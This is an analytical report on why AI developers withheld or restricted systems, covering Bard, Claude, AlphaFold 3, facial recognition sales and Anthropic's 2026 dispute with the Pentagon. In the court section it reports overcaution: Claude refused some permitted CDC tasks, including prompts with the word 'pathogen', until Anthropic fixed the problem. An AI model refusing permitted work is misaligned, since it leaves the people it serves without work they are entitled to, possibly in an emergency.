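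On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. Employees who tested Bard before the launch reported that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave instructions that would lead to a crash. One wrote "please do not launch" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said that Gennai overruled it. She replied that she had added further risks to the list and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

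Google refused to release Meena partly over fairness, then relaxed its fairness standard for new products when it faced competition. This is the best evidence that the company's safety standards were not the only thing holding its chatbots back. It isn't conclusive, because the products differed and Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years.

According to Fox Business, Google said it often reassesses its conditions for release and, with so much excitement about chatbots, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google could also have argued that the marginal risk was low, since ChatGPT was already giving people confident false answers and a second chatbot with similar faults may have added little harm.

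### Anthropic's account of Claude

In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before deploying it publicly. It generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and it aimed to be careful about demonstrating new abilities for similar reasons. It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

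Google worried mainly about what its chatbots would say to users, while Anthropic worried about how other developers would react to seeing a more capable model. Anthropic's concern is a reason to withhold even a chatbot that never says anything harmful, but that reason weakens once a competitor releases something similar.

The explanation rests almost entirely on Anthropic's word. The post gives no test results from 2022 and no date when Claude would have been ready for customers. A young company that had not yet built a product would have behaved in much the same way. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a reputation for restraint, particularly as it began to sell the model.

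CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2023 that policymakers judge developers' intentions by costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. Anthropic's explanation is a weak signal by this standard, because it came after the company had begun deploying Claude and so could not bind the company. Withholding Claude may still have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since it gave OpenAI the chance to reach the public first. In the same post, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments that outsiders could understand and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

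In the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, readers of the post disagreed about what the decision had achieved. One commenter argued that without ChatGPT there would have been no wave of public excitement for a while, since Anthropic was holding Claude back. Another pointed out that Claude still seemed to be ahead of publicly available systems when Anthropic released it. Anthropic's own wording is consistent with this, since it refers to a smaller gap between Claude and those systems. The company may have reduced the release's effect on competitors, but it did not wait until there was no effect.

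### The objection that restraint is backward

Many commentators concluded that Google had been timid. Digital Trends wrote that the company had missed "a golden opportunity" because of "an overly cautious attitude" among its leaders. A missed business opportunity mainly hurts shareholders, but critics can also object to Google's caution on behalf of the public.

While Google and Anthropic waited, people went without a useful tool and couldn't learn from using it. Some Google employees believed that the public should have new technology as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster. For example, thousands of users would have quickly found LaMDA's tendency to invent restaurants, and outside researchers could have studied it.

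The delay also lasted only until a competitor released a chatbot. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already public, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was a mistake to rely on it "for anything important right now". Google then had to respond on a competitor's timetable, and its reviewers lost influence over the launch. On this view, an early and careful LaMDA demonstration would have set a better example for the industry than Bard did.

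A company that holds back too long may have less say over how the technology develops. Google lost two of its leading chatbot researchers. Anthropic wrote that if it was too cautious, the most safety-conscious researchers could end up working with systems far behind the best ones.

The case for a limited demonstration is strong. Google could have shut down a chatbot running on its own servers, whereas it could not have recalled open weights, and it could have admitted a few hundred researchers before anyone else. Meta's experience with Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, shows both the risk and the benefit of a demonstration. Meta put one online for the public in November 2022 and withdrew it within days, after users showed that it produced convincing but false scientific text. The launch was embarrassing, but outsiders found real faults almost immediately, and Meta was able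 to take the demonstration down.

The argument about setting a better example is weaker. Google lowered its standards within weeks of facing competition, so it probably would not have kept them high if it had started the competition itself.

### Whether early release started a race

Supporters of restraint reply that releasing a product can cause the race that critics say makes restraint pointless. Google could have withdrawn a LaMDA demonstration, but its competitors would already have seen what the system could do. The order of events fits this reply. Google kept its chatbots private for nearly three years after announcing Meena, and declared a code red only after ChatGPT's success. It then announced Bard the day before Microsoft said at an event that it was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine.

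Fear of a less careful competitor can also be mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an explosive chain reaction. At first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

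If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, it might have started the race that ChatGPT set off 18 months sooner, and Character Technologies or another start-up might have started it a few months later if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so the time Google withheld its chatbots does not measure how long it delayed a race.

Even without a counterfactual, the episode shows that Google's launch standards changed when its competitive position did, and that Google's and Anthropic's restraint did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. Waiting may still have gained time, even though the public eventually got chatbots.

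### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer is careful and none is greedy, one of them may still release a harmful system. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They describe a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Each member estimates the action's value separately, with random errors. If the action is harmful, most members may recognise this, but it will still happen if one member is too optimistic.

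The problem resembles one in auctions, where the bidder who values the item most wins, and so has often overestimated its value. Similarly, the developer with the most favourable estimate decides whether a model comes out, even if the average estimate is accurate.

Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all of them judge correctly and none releases is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five developers and a *p* of 20 percent, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

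| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one wrongly does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The table also shows that one developer's restraint may achieve little. If one of the five commits to never releasing, the chance of a harmful release falls only from 67 to 59 percent. If three commit, the chance is still 36 percent.

A shared decision makes a harmful release much less likely. If the five vote and follow the majority, a harmful system is released only if at least three of them misjudge it, and the chance of that is about 6 percent. But if the developers misjudge safe systems equally often, the majority will also block about 6 percent of those, whereas almost all of them would be released if each developer acted alone.

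Developers who cannot consult one another can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should estimate the release's value assuming that all the others have judged it harmful. In one version of their model, a developer acting alone should release if its estimate is above zero, but with four developers, each should release only if its estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the error. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have treated Google's long refusal to release its chatbot as some evidence against releasing ChatGPT, though weak evidence, because Google was also protecting its reputation.

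The numbers depend on the errors being independent. If all five developers relied on the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 20 percent whether or not they voted. The model also leaves out that real companies profit from releasing, which probably biases their estimates in the same direction. A vote among companies would not remove a bias they share. Bostrom and colleagues discuss including everyone the decision would affect.

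The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. If a release needed every developer's approval, the most pessimistic developer would block many beneficial systems. So the argument supports shared decisions, but not a general preference for withholding.

Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this record as a reason to reject the paper's conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, though neither side has counted them. They add that past societies may have discouraged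 independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it.

AI companies have a commercial incentive to release, so excessive deference is probably not their main problem. Anthropic has since made a similar argument for acting together. In June 2026 it suggested that slower AI development might benefit the world if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

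### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

A stronger version of the "backward" objection holds that delay is futile because someone will always build a useful technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected historical evidence against this claim in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), published less than four months before ChatGPT appeared. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years.

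Many of the delays had little to do with caution. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Cost and risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and conflicts of interest among officials did the same for French hovertrains. Maas found only a few cases in which restraint seemed to come from real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public opinion.

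These examples refute the claim that delay never works. They don't show how often it works, because Maas looked for cases of restraint and did not compare them with all the technologies people built as soon as they could. Maas argued that the list is probably too short, since abandoned projects leave fewer records. But some abandoned projects may have been impractical and would have failed even without restraint.

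The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which Bostrom and colleagues describe, is closer to the decisions that AI developers face. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

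Maas warned that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Developers were more likely to give up a technology if it needed many years of work before it could earn money, if one institution controlled it, or if the public disliked it. Chatbots had none of these features by 2022. LaMDA and ChatGPT both used the Transformer, a design that Google had made freely available in 2017 and that several companies could build on. De Freitas and Shazeer offered the public their own chatbot only about a year after leaving Google.

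## The withheld code of AlphaFold 3

Google gave away the Transformer, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, let anyone download AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind withheld the code of the next version, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Drug developers want these predictions because a drug usually works by attaching to a protein, and measuring the structure in a laboratory is slow and expensive.

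DeepMind and its drug-development sister company, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without its code or weights. Six months later, after scientists protested publicly, the companies released the code and let academic researchers apply for the weights. The dispute raised the common objection that companies withhold AI systems for commercial reasons and use safety as a cover.

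### What the companies published

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described one model that beat specialised tools at almost every kind of prediction tested. *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, in the companies' tests, the model correctly predicted 76 percent of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier software. For interactions with DNA, the figures were 65 and 28 percent.

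The paper came with pseudocode, a detailed description of the algorithms that a programmer still has to turn into working software. DeepMind had trained the model on public data, so a skilled team could in principle rebuild it. Others could use the AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research. It allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only certain small molecules, which excluded potential drugs.

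### Which reason applied to which restriction

DeepMind discussed biosecurity to explain why releasing AlphaFold 3 was acceptable. John Jumper, who led the protein team, told Kahn that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) wrote for DeepMind, in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, that the model "can be safely released". They meant release through the server, so they may still have considered downloadable code more dangerous.

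DeepMind gave a commercial reason for the server's limits. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said the company had to make the model accessible while "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as The Decoder (2024) reported. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 in its own work. In January 2024 it had announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis together worth nearly $3 billion, according to Drug Discovery and Development (2024).

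*Nature* linked biosecurity to the missing code. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal considers many factors when it decides whether authors must share code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024)). She was describing a general policy and did not say that this code was dangerous. DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay reprinted by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB).

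The charge that safety served as a cover therefore doesn't fit DeepMind very well, since Kohli stated the commercial motive openly. It fits *Nature* somewhat better, because Skipper's answer could leave readers thinking safety was the deciding factor.

Biosecurity is also a weak explanation for what the companies kept back. Skilled teams could rebuild the model from the pseudocode, so withholding the code mainly slowed people with less skill. Those people would also have needed a good knowledge of biology to use AlphaFold 3, and a laboratory to make anything it predicted. Biosecurity can hardly explain why *Nature*'s reviewers did not get the code, since a journal can ask reviewers to keep material confidential.

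### The open letter and *Nature*'s reply

On 11 May, Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and nine other scientists posted an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024). One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 650 people had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* put the eventual number above 1,000.

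Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions. They objected to DeepMind using the prestige of a scientific journal for results that others could not reproduce or build on. In their view, the companies had disclosed about as much as one would expect in an announcement on a company website. They made three specific complaints:

- Reviewers could not test the software.
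- Ten predictions a day were too few to check the paper's broad claims, and nobody outside could test the claims about new drug-like molecules at all.
- Turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and researchers might still be unable to confirm that their version matched the original.

The second complaint can be quantified. Abramson and colleagues evaluated the model on 8,856 recently published structures. One person using the server would have needed almost two and a half years to repeat the evaluation, even if the server had accepted every molecule. Several people could have divided up the work, and anyone could compare a few predictions with newly measured structures. Outsiders could therefore partly check the claims about ordinary protein complexes, but not the claims about drugs, which were the most commercially important claims.

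Skipper replied that *Nature*'s policy is to make code available "upon reasonable request", but that it allows exceptions and then asks authors for alternatives such as pseudocode. Undark (2024), which first published the essay ASBMB reprinted, quoted a stricter editorial policy requiring authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". MR Online reported that *Nature* acknowledged the debate in a 22 May editorial and asked readers how it could promote open science.

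The pseudocode proved useful to other developers, which supports Skipper's position. But it was a poor substitute for the code during peer review, because a reviewer cannot spend months writing software before judging a paper. *Nature* could have let Dunbrack run the program confidentially without publishing the code.

The companies yielded sooner than the journal did. After more than 500 people signed the open letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's head of AI, announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

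### The conditional release in November 2024

DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only. Researchers who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, software developer Tom Goddard wrote in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). In early 2026 DeepMind still granted the weights "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion", according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

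These terms fall between restricted access and open weights, because DeepMind chooses who gets the model but approved researchers run it on their own computers.

The release did make closer scrutiny possible. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), for example, tested whether AlphaFold 3's predictions could be reproduced on three kinds of computer chip. The researchers published their inputs, code and results, but anyone who wants to repeat the test still has to get the weights from DeepMind.

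### Reproductions and open alternatives

Several groups had meanwhile built, or were building, models of the same kind that anyone could use:

- Boltz-1 appeared on 20 November 2024. Its successor, Boltz-2, which scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025, also predicts how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) judged that AlphaFold 3 still predicted structures better than either.
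- Protenix, whose developers called it a comprehensive reproduction of AlphaFold 3, was available by December 2025, when Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SeedFold*, cited it alongside several similar models.
- OpenFold3 came out in October 2025 (Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). Drug companies help fund the OpenFold project because they do not want to depend on Google. The project publishes its training data as well as its code, which DeepMind did not do for AlphaFold 3.
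- ESMFold2 followed in May 2026. Its developer, Biohub (2026), claims state-of-the-art accuracy for it.
- OpenDDE, from the company Aureka (2026), followed in July 2026. By Aureka's own account, its top-ranked predictions of how antibodies bind to their targets were correct in 51 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the test.
- OpenBind-0 came out in August 2026 with 717 newly measured structures for testing such models, as Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reported.

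By February 2026, models of this kind had come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. DeepMind has since dissolved its AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded the field's main prediction contest, doubted the breakup would do much harm "because other people are now doing it, too" (Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*).

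The open models are probably still behind the best private one. In February 2026 Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, which it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of drug binding. The company published a 27-page report with few details of the method and said it had no plans to reveal more.

IsoDDE also complicates the open letter's argument. Isomorphic announced it in a company report rather than a journal, much as Wankowicz and colleagues had recommended for results that others cannot reproduce. Scientists learned less from that report than from the AlphaFold 3 paper. The protest may not have influenced Isomorphic's choice. But if a journal insists on code, some companies may publish elsewhere and disclose less, which is the best argument for *Nature*'s leniency.

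### Whom the restriction delayed

The effect depended heavily on who wanted to use the model and for what.

| User | May to November 2024 | After the November release |
|---|---|---|
| Academic who needed a few predictions | Ten a day, no potential drugs | Could run the model freely once approved |
| Academic running large studies or developing methods | Had to wait or rebuild the model from pseudocode | Could run and modify the code once approved |
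| Drug company outside Alphabet, Google's parent | No permitted use | Still no permitted use, but could turn to open alternatives |
| Isomorphic Labs | Full use | Full use |

Academics who needed the code therefore waited about six months. The licence mattered more to outside companies than the missing code, because they could not have used the code legally even if DeepMind had published it in May. The public server was still closed to commercial users in June 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*). Companies got a substitute, Boltz-1, nine days after DeepMind's November release. Nobody could have built and trained such a model in nine days, so its developers had presumably relied largely on the pseudocode.

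The restriction also made several teams spend money and computing time rebuilding something that already existed. Some of that effort was useful, because the new models came with training data, permission for commercial use, or abilities that AlphaFold 3 lacked. But if AlphaFold 3 had been seriously dangerous, these copies would have ended most of the restriction's protection within months.

On the public evidence, safety did not justify withholding the code. DeepMind's consultation had found that the benefits far outweighed the risk, and nobody published an assessment showing that downloadable code would be much riskier. Protecting Isomorphic's business was a legitimate reason for a company to keep its software private, but a much weaker reason for a journal to publish claims that its reviewers could not test.

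### How to tell safety from profit

Keeping code private hinders both rivals and malicious users, so that choice alone doesn't show whether a developer feared misuse or wanted to protect a drug business. Outsiders need to look at details the developer would have handled differently depending on its motive.

DeepMind's licence for AlphaFold 3 separates commercial from non-commercial use. A developer worried about biological weapons would instead restrict users or uses according to danger, for example by blocking work on toxins or by asking both universities and companies for evidence of safe laboratories. The licence also covers the model's predictions, so *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* had to publish its AlphaFold 3 results under terms that forbid commercial use. A predicted structure does not become more dangerous when a drug company reads it, so this condition almost certainly protects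 a business. The approval form for the weights is harder to interpret, since DeepMind could use it to screen out either dangerous applicants or commercial ones.

This test works only when the developer treats paying or competing users differently from others. It would reveal little about a company that earns its income by selling access to vetted customers, because the vetting could serve both purposes.

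DeepMind's treatment of commercial users also suggests a commercial motive for withholding the code. Isomorphic could use the model to design drugs for its partners, but rival companies could not use it even on DeepMind's server, where DeepMind could have monitored their requests. Giving rivals supervised access would have addressed many safety concerns, but Isomorphic would have lost its advantage.

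The reasons given for lifting a restriction can also suggest why it was imposed. If DeepMind had withheld the code for safety, it would have had good reason to announce a new test result or safeguard when it changed its mind. It promised the release within days of the open letter, and Isomorphic Labs (2024) later explained only that the code and weights were meant "to help advance research". Abramson and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024) to the *Nature* paper gave no reason. The companies may have reviewed the risks again in private, but the protest was the only change outsiders could see between the refusal and the promise.

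## Refusing police and military uses of AI

Some developers have turned customers away because they would use AI for purposes such as identifying suspects for the police or selecting targets in a war, whereas DeepMind's licence for AlphaFold 3 excludes commercial users whatever their purpose. Between 2018 and 2020, four large US technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition software. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In response, the defence secretary called the company's conduct cowardly, and the government tried to cut it off from federal work.

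### How four companies limited facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with stored pictures and suggests who the person might be. In December 2018 Google said its cloud business would not offer a general-purpose version until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Microsoft kept selling its software but refused some buyers. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft refused because it expected the software to misidentify women and minorities too often. Smith said the company had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across a foreign capital, but had agreed to supply it to an American prison.

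IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced further limits within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd.

| Company | Announced limit | What would end it | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2018 | No general-purpose service for any customer | Answers to technical and policy questions | Offered approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities (2019) |
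| IBM, 8 June 2020 | No general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software | No condition given | Won a UK biometrics contract (reported in 2023) |
| Amazon, 10 June 2020 | No police use of its Rekognition service, though groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it | One year passing | Extended the pause indefinitely (2021) |
| Microsoft, 11 June 2020 | No sales to US police departments | A national law grounded in human rights | Made new customers apply for access (2022); barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI Service for facial recognition (2024) |

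In these announcements, only Amazon and Microsoft singled out the police. Microsoft's promise did not mention federal agencies or foreign police forces. Google and IBM declined to sell a type of product to anyone, which is closer to withholding than to selective refusal.

The wording of the announcement mattered most in IBM's case. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a system that matches faces and fingerprints for the police and immigration services. IBM answered that the system was not general-purpose, could not process live video and did not serve mass surveillance. That is consistent with the wording of its 2020 announcement. But many people who read the announcement during the protests probably thought IBM had stopped helping police recognise faces, which it had not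 promised to do.

### The evidence on errors

Much of the case against police use rested on uneven error rates. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. This result showed bias in such programs, but it did not measure the risk of a false arrest, because police rarely need software to guess someone's gender.

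A December 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was more relevant to police work. It found that many programs falsely matched two photographs 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Suppose a program falsely matches 1 in 10,000 white people to someone on a wanted list. At those ratios, if police scan 100,000 white people and 100,000 African Americans, they will wrongly flag 10 white people and between 100 and 1,000 African Americans. Some of the most accurate programs showed little difference between groups when searching a database, so the size of the problem depended on which program a police force bought, as well as how it set the threshold for a match.

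False matches have led to wrongful arrests. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts how Robert Williams, a Black man from Michigan, spent 30 hours in custody after a $5.5 million system matched him to blurry footage of a watch thief. The system came from DataWorks Plus, a specialist supplier, so a refusal by Google, IBM, Amazon or Microsoft would not have prevented his arrest.

A company that refuses police customers only because its software makes mistakes will have no reason to refuse once error rates fall, even if police use the software to follow lawful protesters. Prospect argued that where surveillance mostly penalises poor and marginalised people, refusing may be better than improving the software. By 2023 more than 20 US cities and states had banned or restricted police use of the technology, although some later reversed their decisions. A company that refused police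 customers where bans existed was acting in line with elected officials, whereas Anthropic's refusal in 2026 put it in direct conflict with an elected government.

### The terms Anthropic would not accept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms, which the two sides largely did not dispute. The military used a version called Claude Gov under looser rules than ordinary customers had. It could use the model for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,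 in which a machine rather than a person decides to kill.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude Gov or enforce the limits by technical means. The department did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to a military platform called GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, a senior defence official. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department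 to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities, called the company's concerns understandable, and said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

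Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He also offered to help the department move to another provider, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

### What the government did

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. In a statement on X, Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic would have to keep supplying its technology for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

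The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) disputed his legal authority to do this. The company argued that a designation could cover only contractors' use of Claude in work for the department, not their other uses. It also said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

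### Whether Hegseth called the refusal cowardly

*Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces in full Hegseth's statement of 27 February. In it he accused Anthropic and Amodei of trying to "strong-arm" the military into submission, and called this "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling". He was applying "cowardly" to the pressure he believed the company had put on the government, not to developers in general who withhold or delay AI systems.

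The charge of cowardice is hard to sustain, because the word usually means failing to do one's duty in order to avoid personal harm. Anthropic faced a deadline, with a contract worth up to $200 million at stake and a threat to its other business, and accepting Hegseth's clause would have been easier. In court it presented evidence that the designation could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

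A more serious version of the charge is that Anthropic protected its conscience while soldiers bore the risk. Hegseth wrote that the company had put ideology above American lives. If Claude without restrictions would have saved troops, then Anthropic's refusal harmed other people. But Anthropic also appealed to the safety of troops, arguing that an unreliable weapon would endanger both them and civilians. The two sides disagree about how well the model works, and calling either one cowardly or brave doesn't settle that.

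The charge of virtue-signalling is about Anthropic's motive. One commenter on the forum noted that the company had gained attention and downloads from its conflict with the Pentagon, so the refusal could have been partly marketing. However, Anthropic had explained its two limits in private emails for weeks before the ultimatum, and it could not have known whether new customers would make up for the ones it might lose. A refusal that risks losing customers is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's 2023 explanation for having held back the first Claude, which it gave after it had begun selling the model.

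### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. It filed one in a federal district court in California and the other directly in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

The California case ended first. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Hegseth's designation was arbitrary and went beyond the statute. The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. It was based mainly on the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, which the government no longer defended. Just after the ban, the department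 was still pursuing a contract with the company, telling it "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the department remained free to buy AI from whomever it liked.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, then ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May and said she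 saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The judges differed partly because they considered different kinds of control. Anthropic cannot intervene in Claude Gov while the military is using it. But it trains the model, and training affects which requests the model will refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the majority thought this influence and the theoretical possibility of later updates were enough. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

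One such problem involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, wrote that Anthropic had programmed Claude to refuse the word "pathogen", and that this had hindered the agency's work. In the California court's milder account, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Even so, the episode shows why a customer might worry about refusals that a supplier has trained into a model, since these, unlike contract terms, can stop the model from answering in an emergency.

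The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

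Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, and neither had to decide whether Anthropic was right to refuse.

### Unreliable systems and people's rights

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It would not allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it did not think current models were reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. A developer is well placed to argue this because it has tested the model and knows how it fails. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from this knowledge and were not a judgement on how to run military operations.

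The military could reply that it tests weapons too, and knows more than Anthropic about combat. The Internet Governance Project reported that AI-enabled systems in Ukraine hit targets three to four times as often, with fewer human losses. It also thought Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" imprecise, because no existing weapon makes the whole decision to kill by itself. These points weaken the case for a permanent ban, which Anthropic had not asked for. Its stated objection was to today's models, so better test results could remove it. Success with one system in Ukraine also does not show that a general-purpose language model such as Claude would do as well. But Anthropic's statement of 27 February contained no test results, so the public had to trust its account of how unreliable Claude was.

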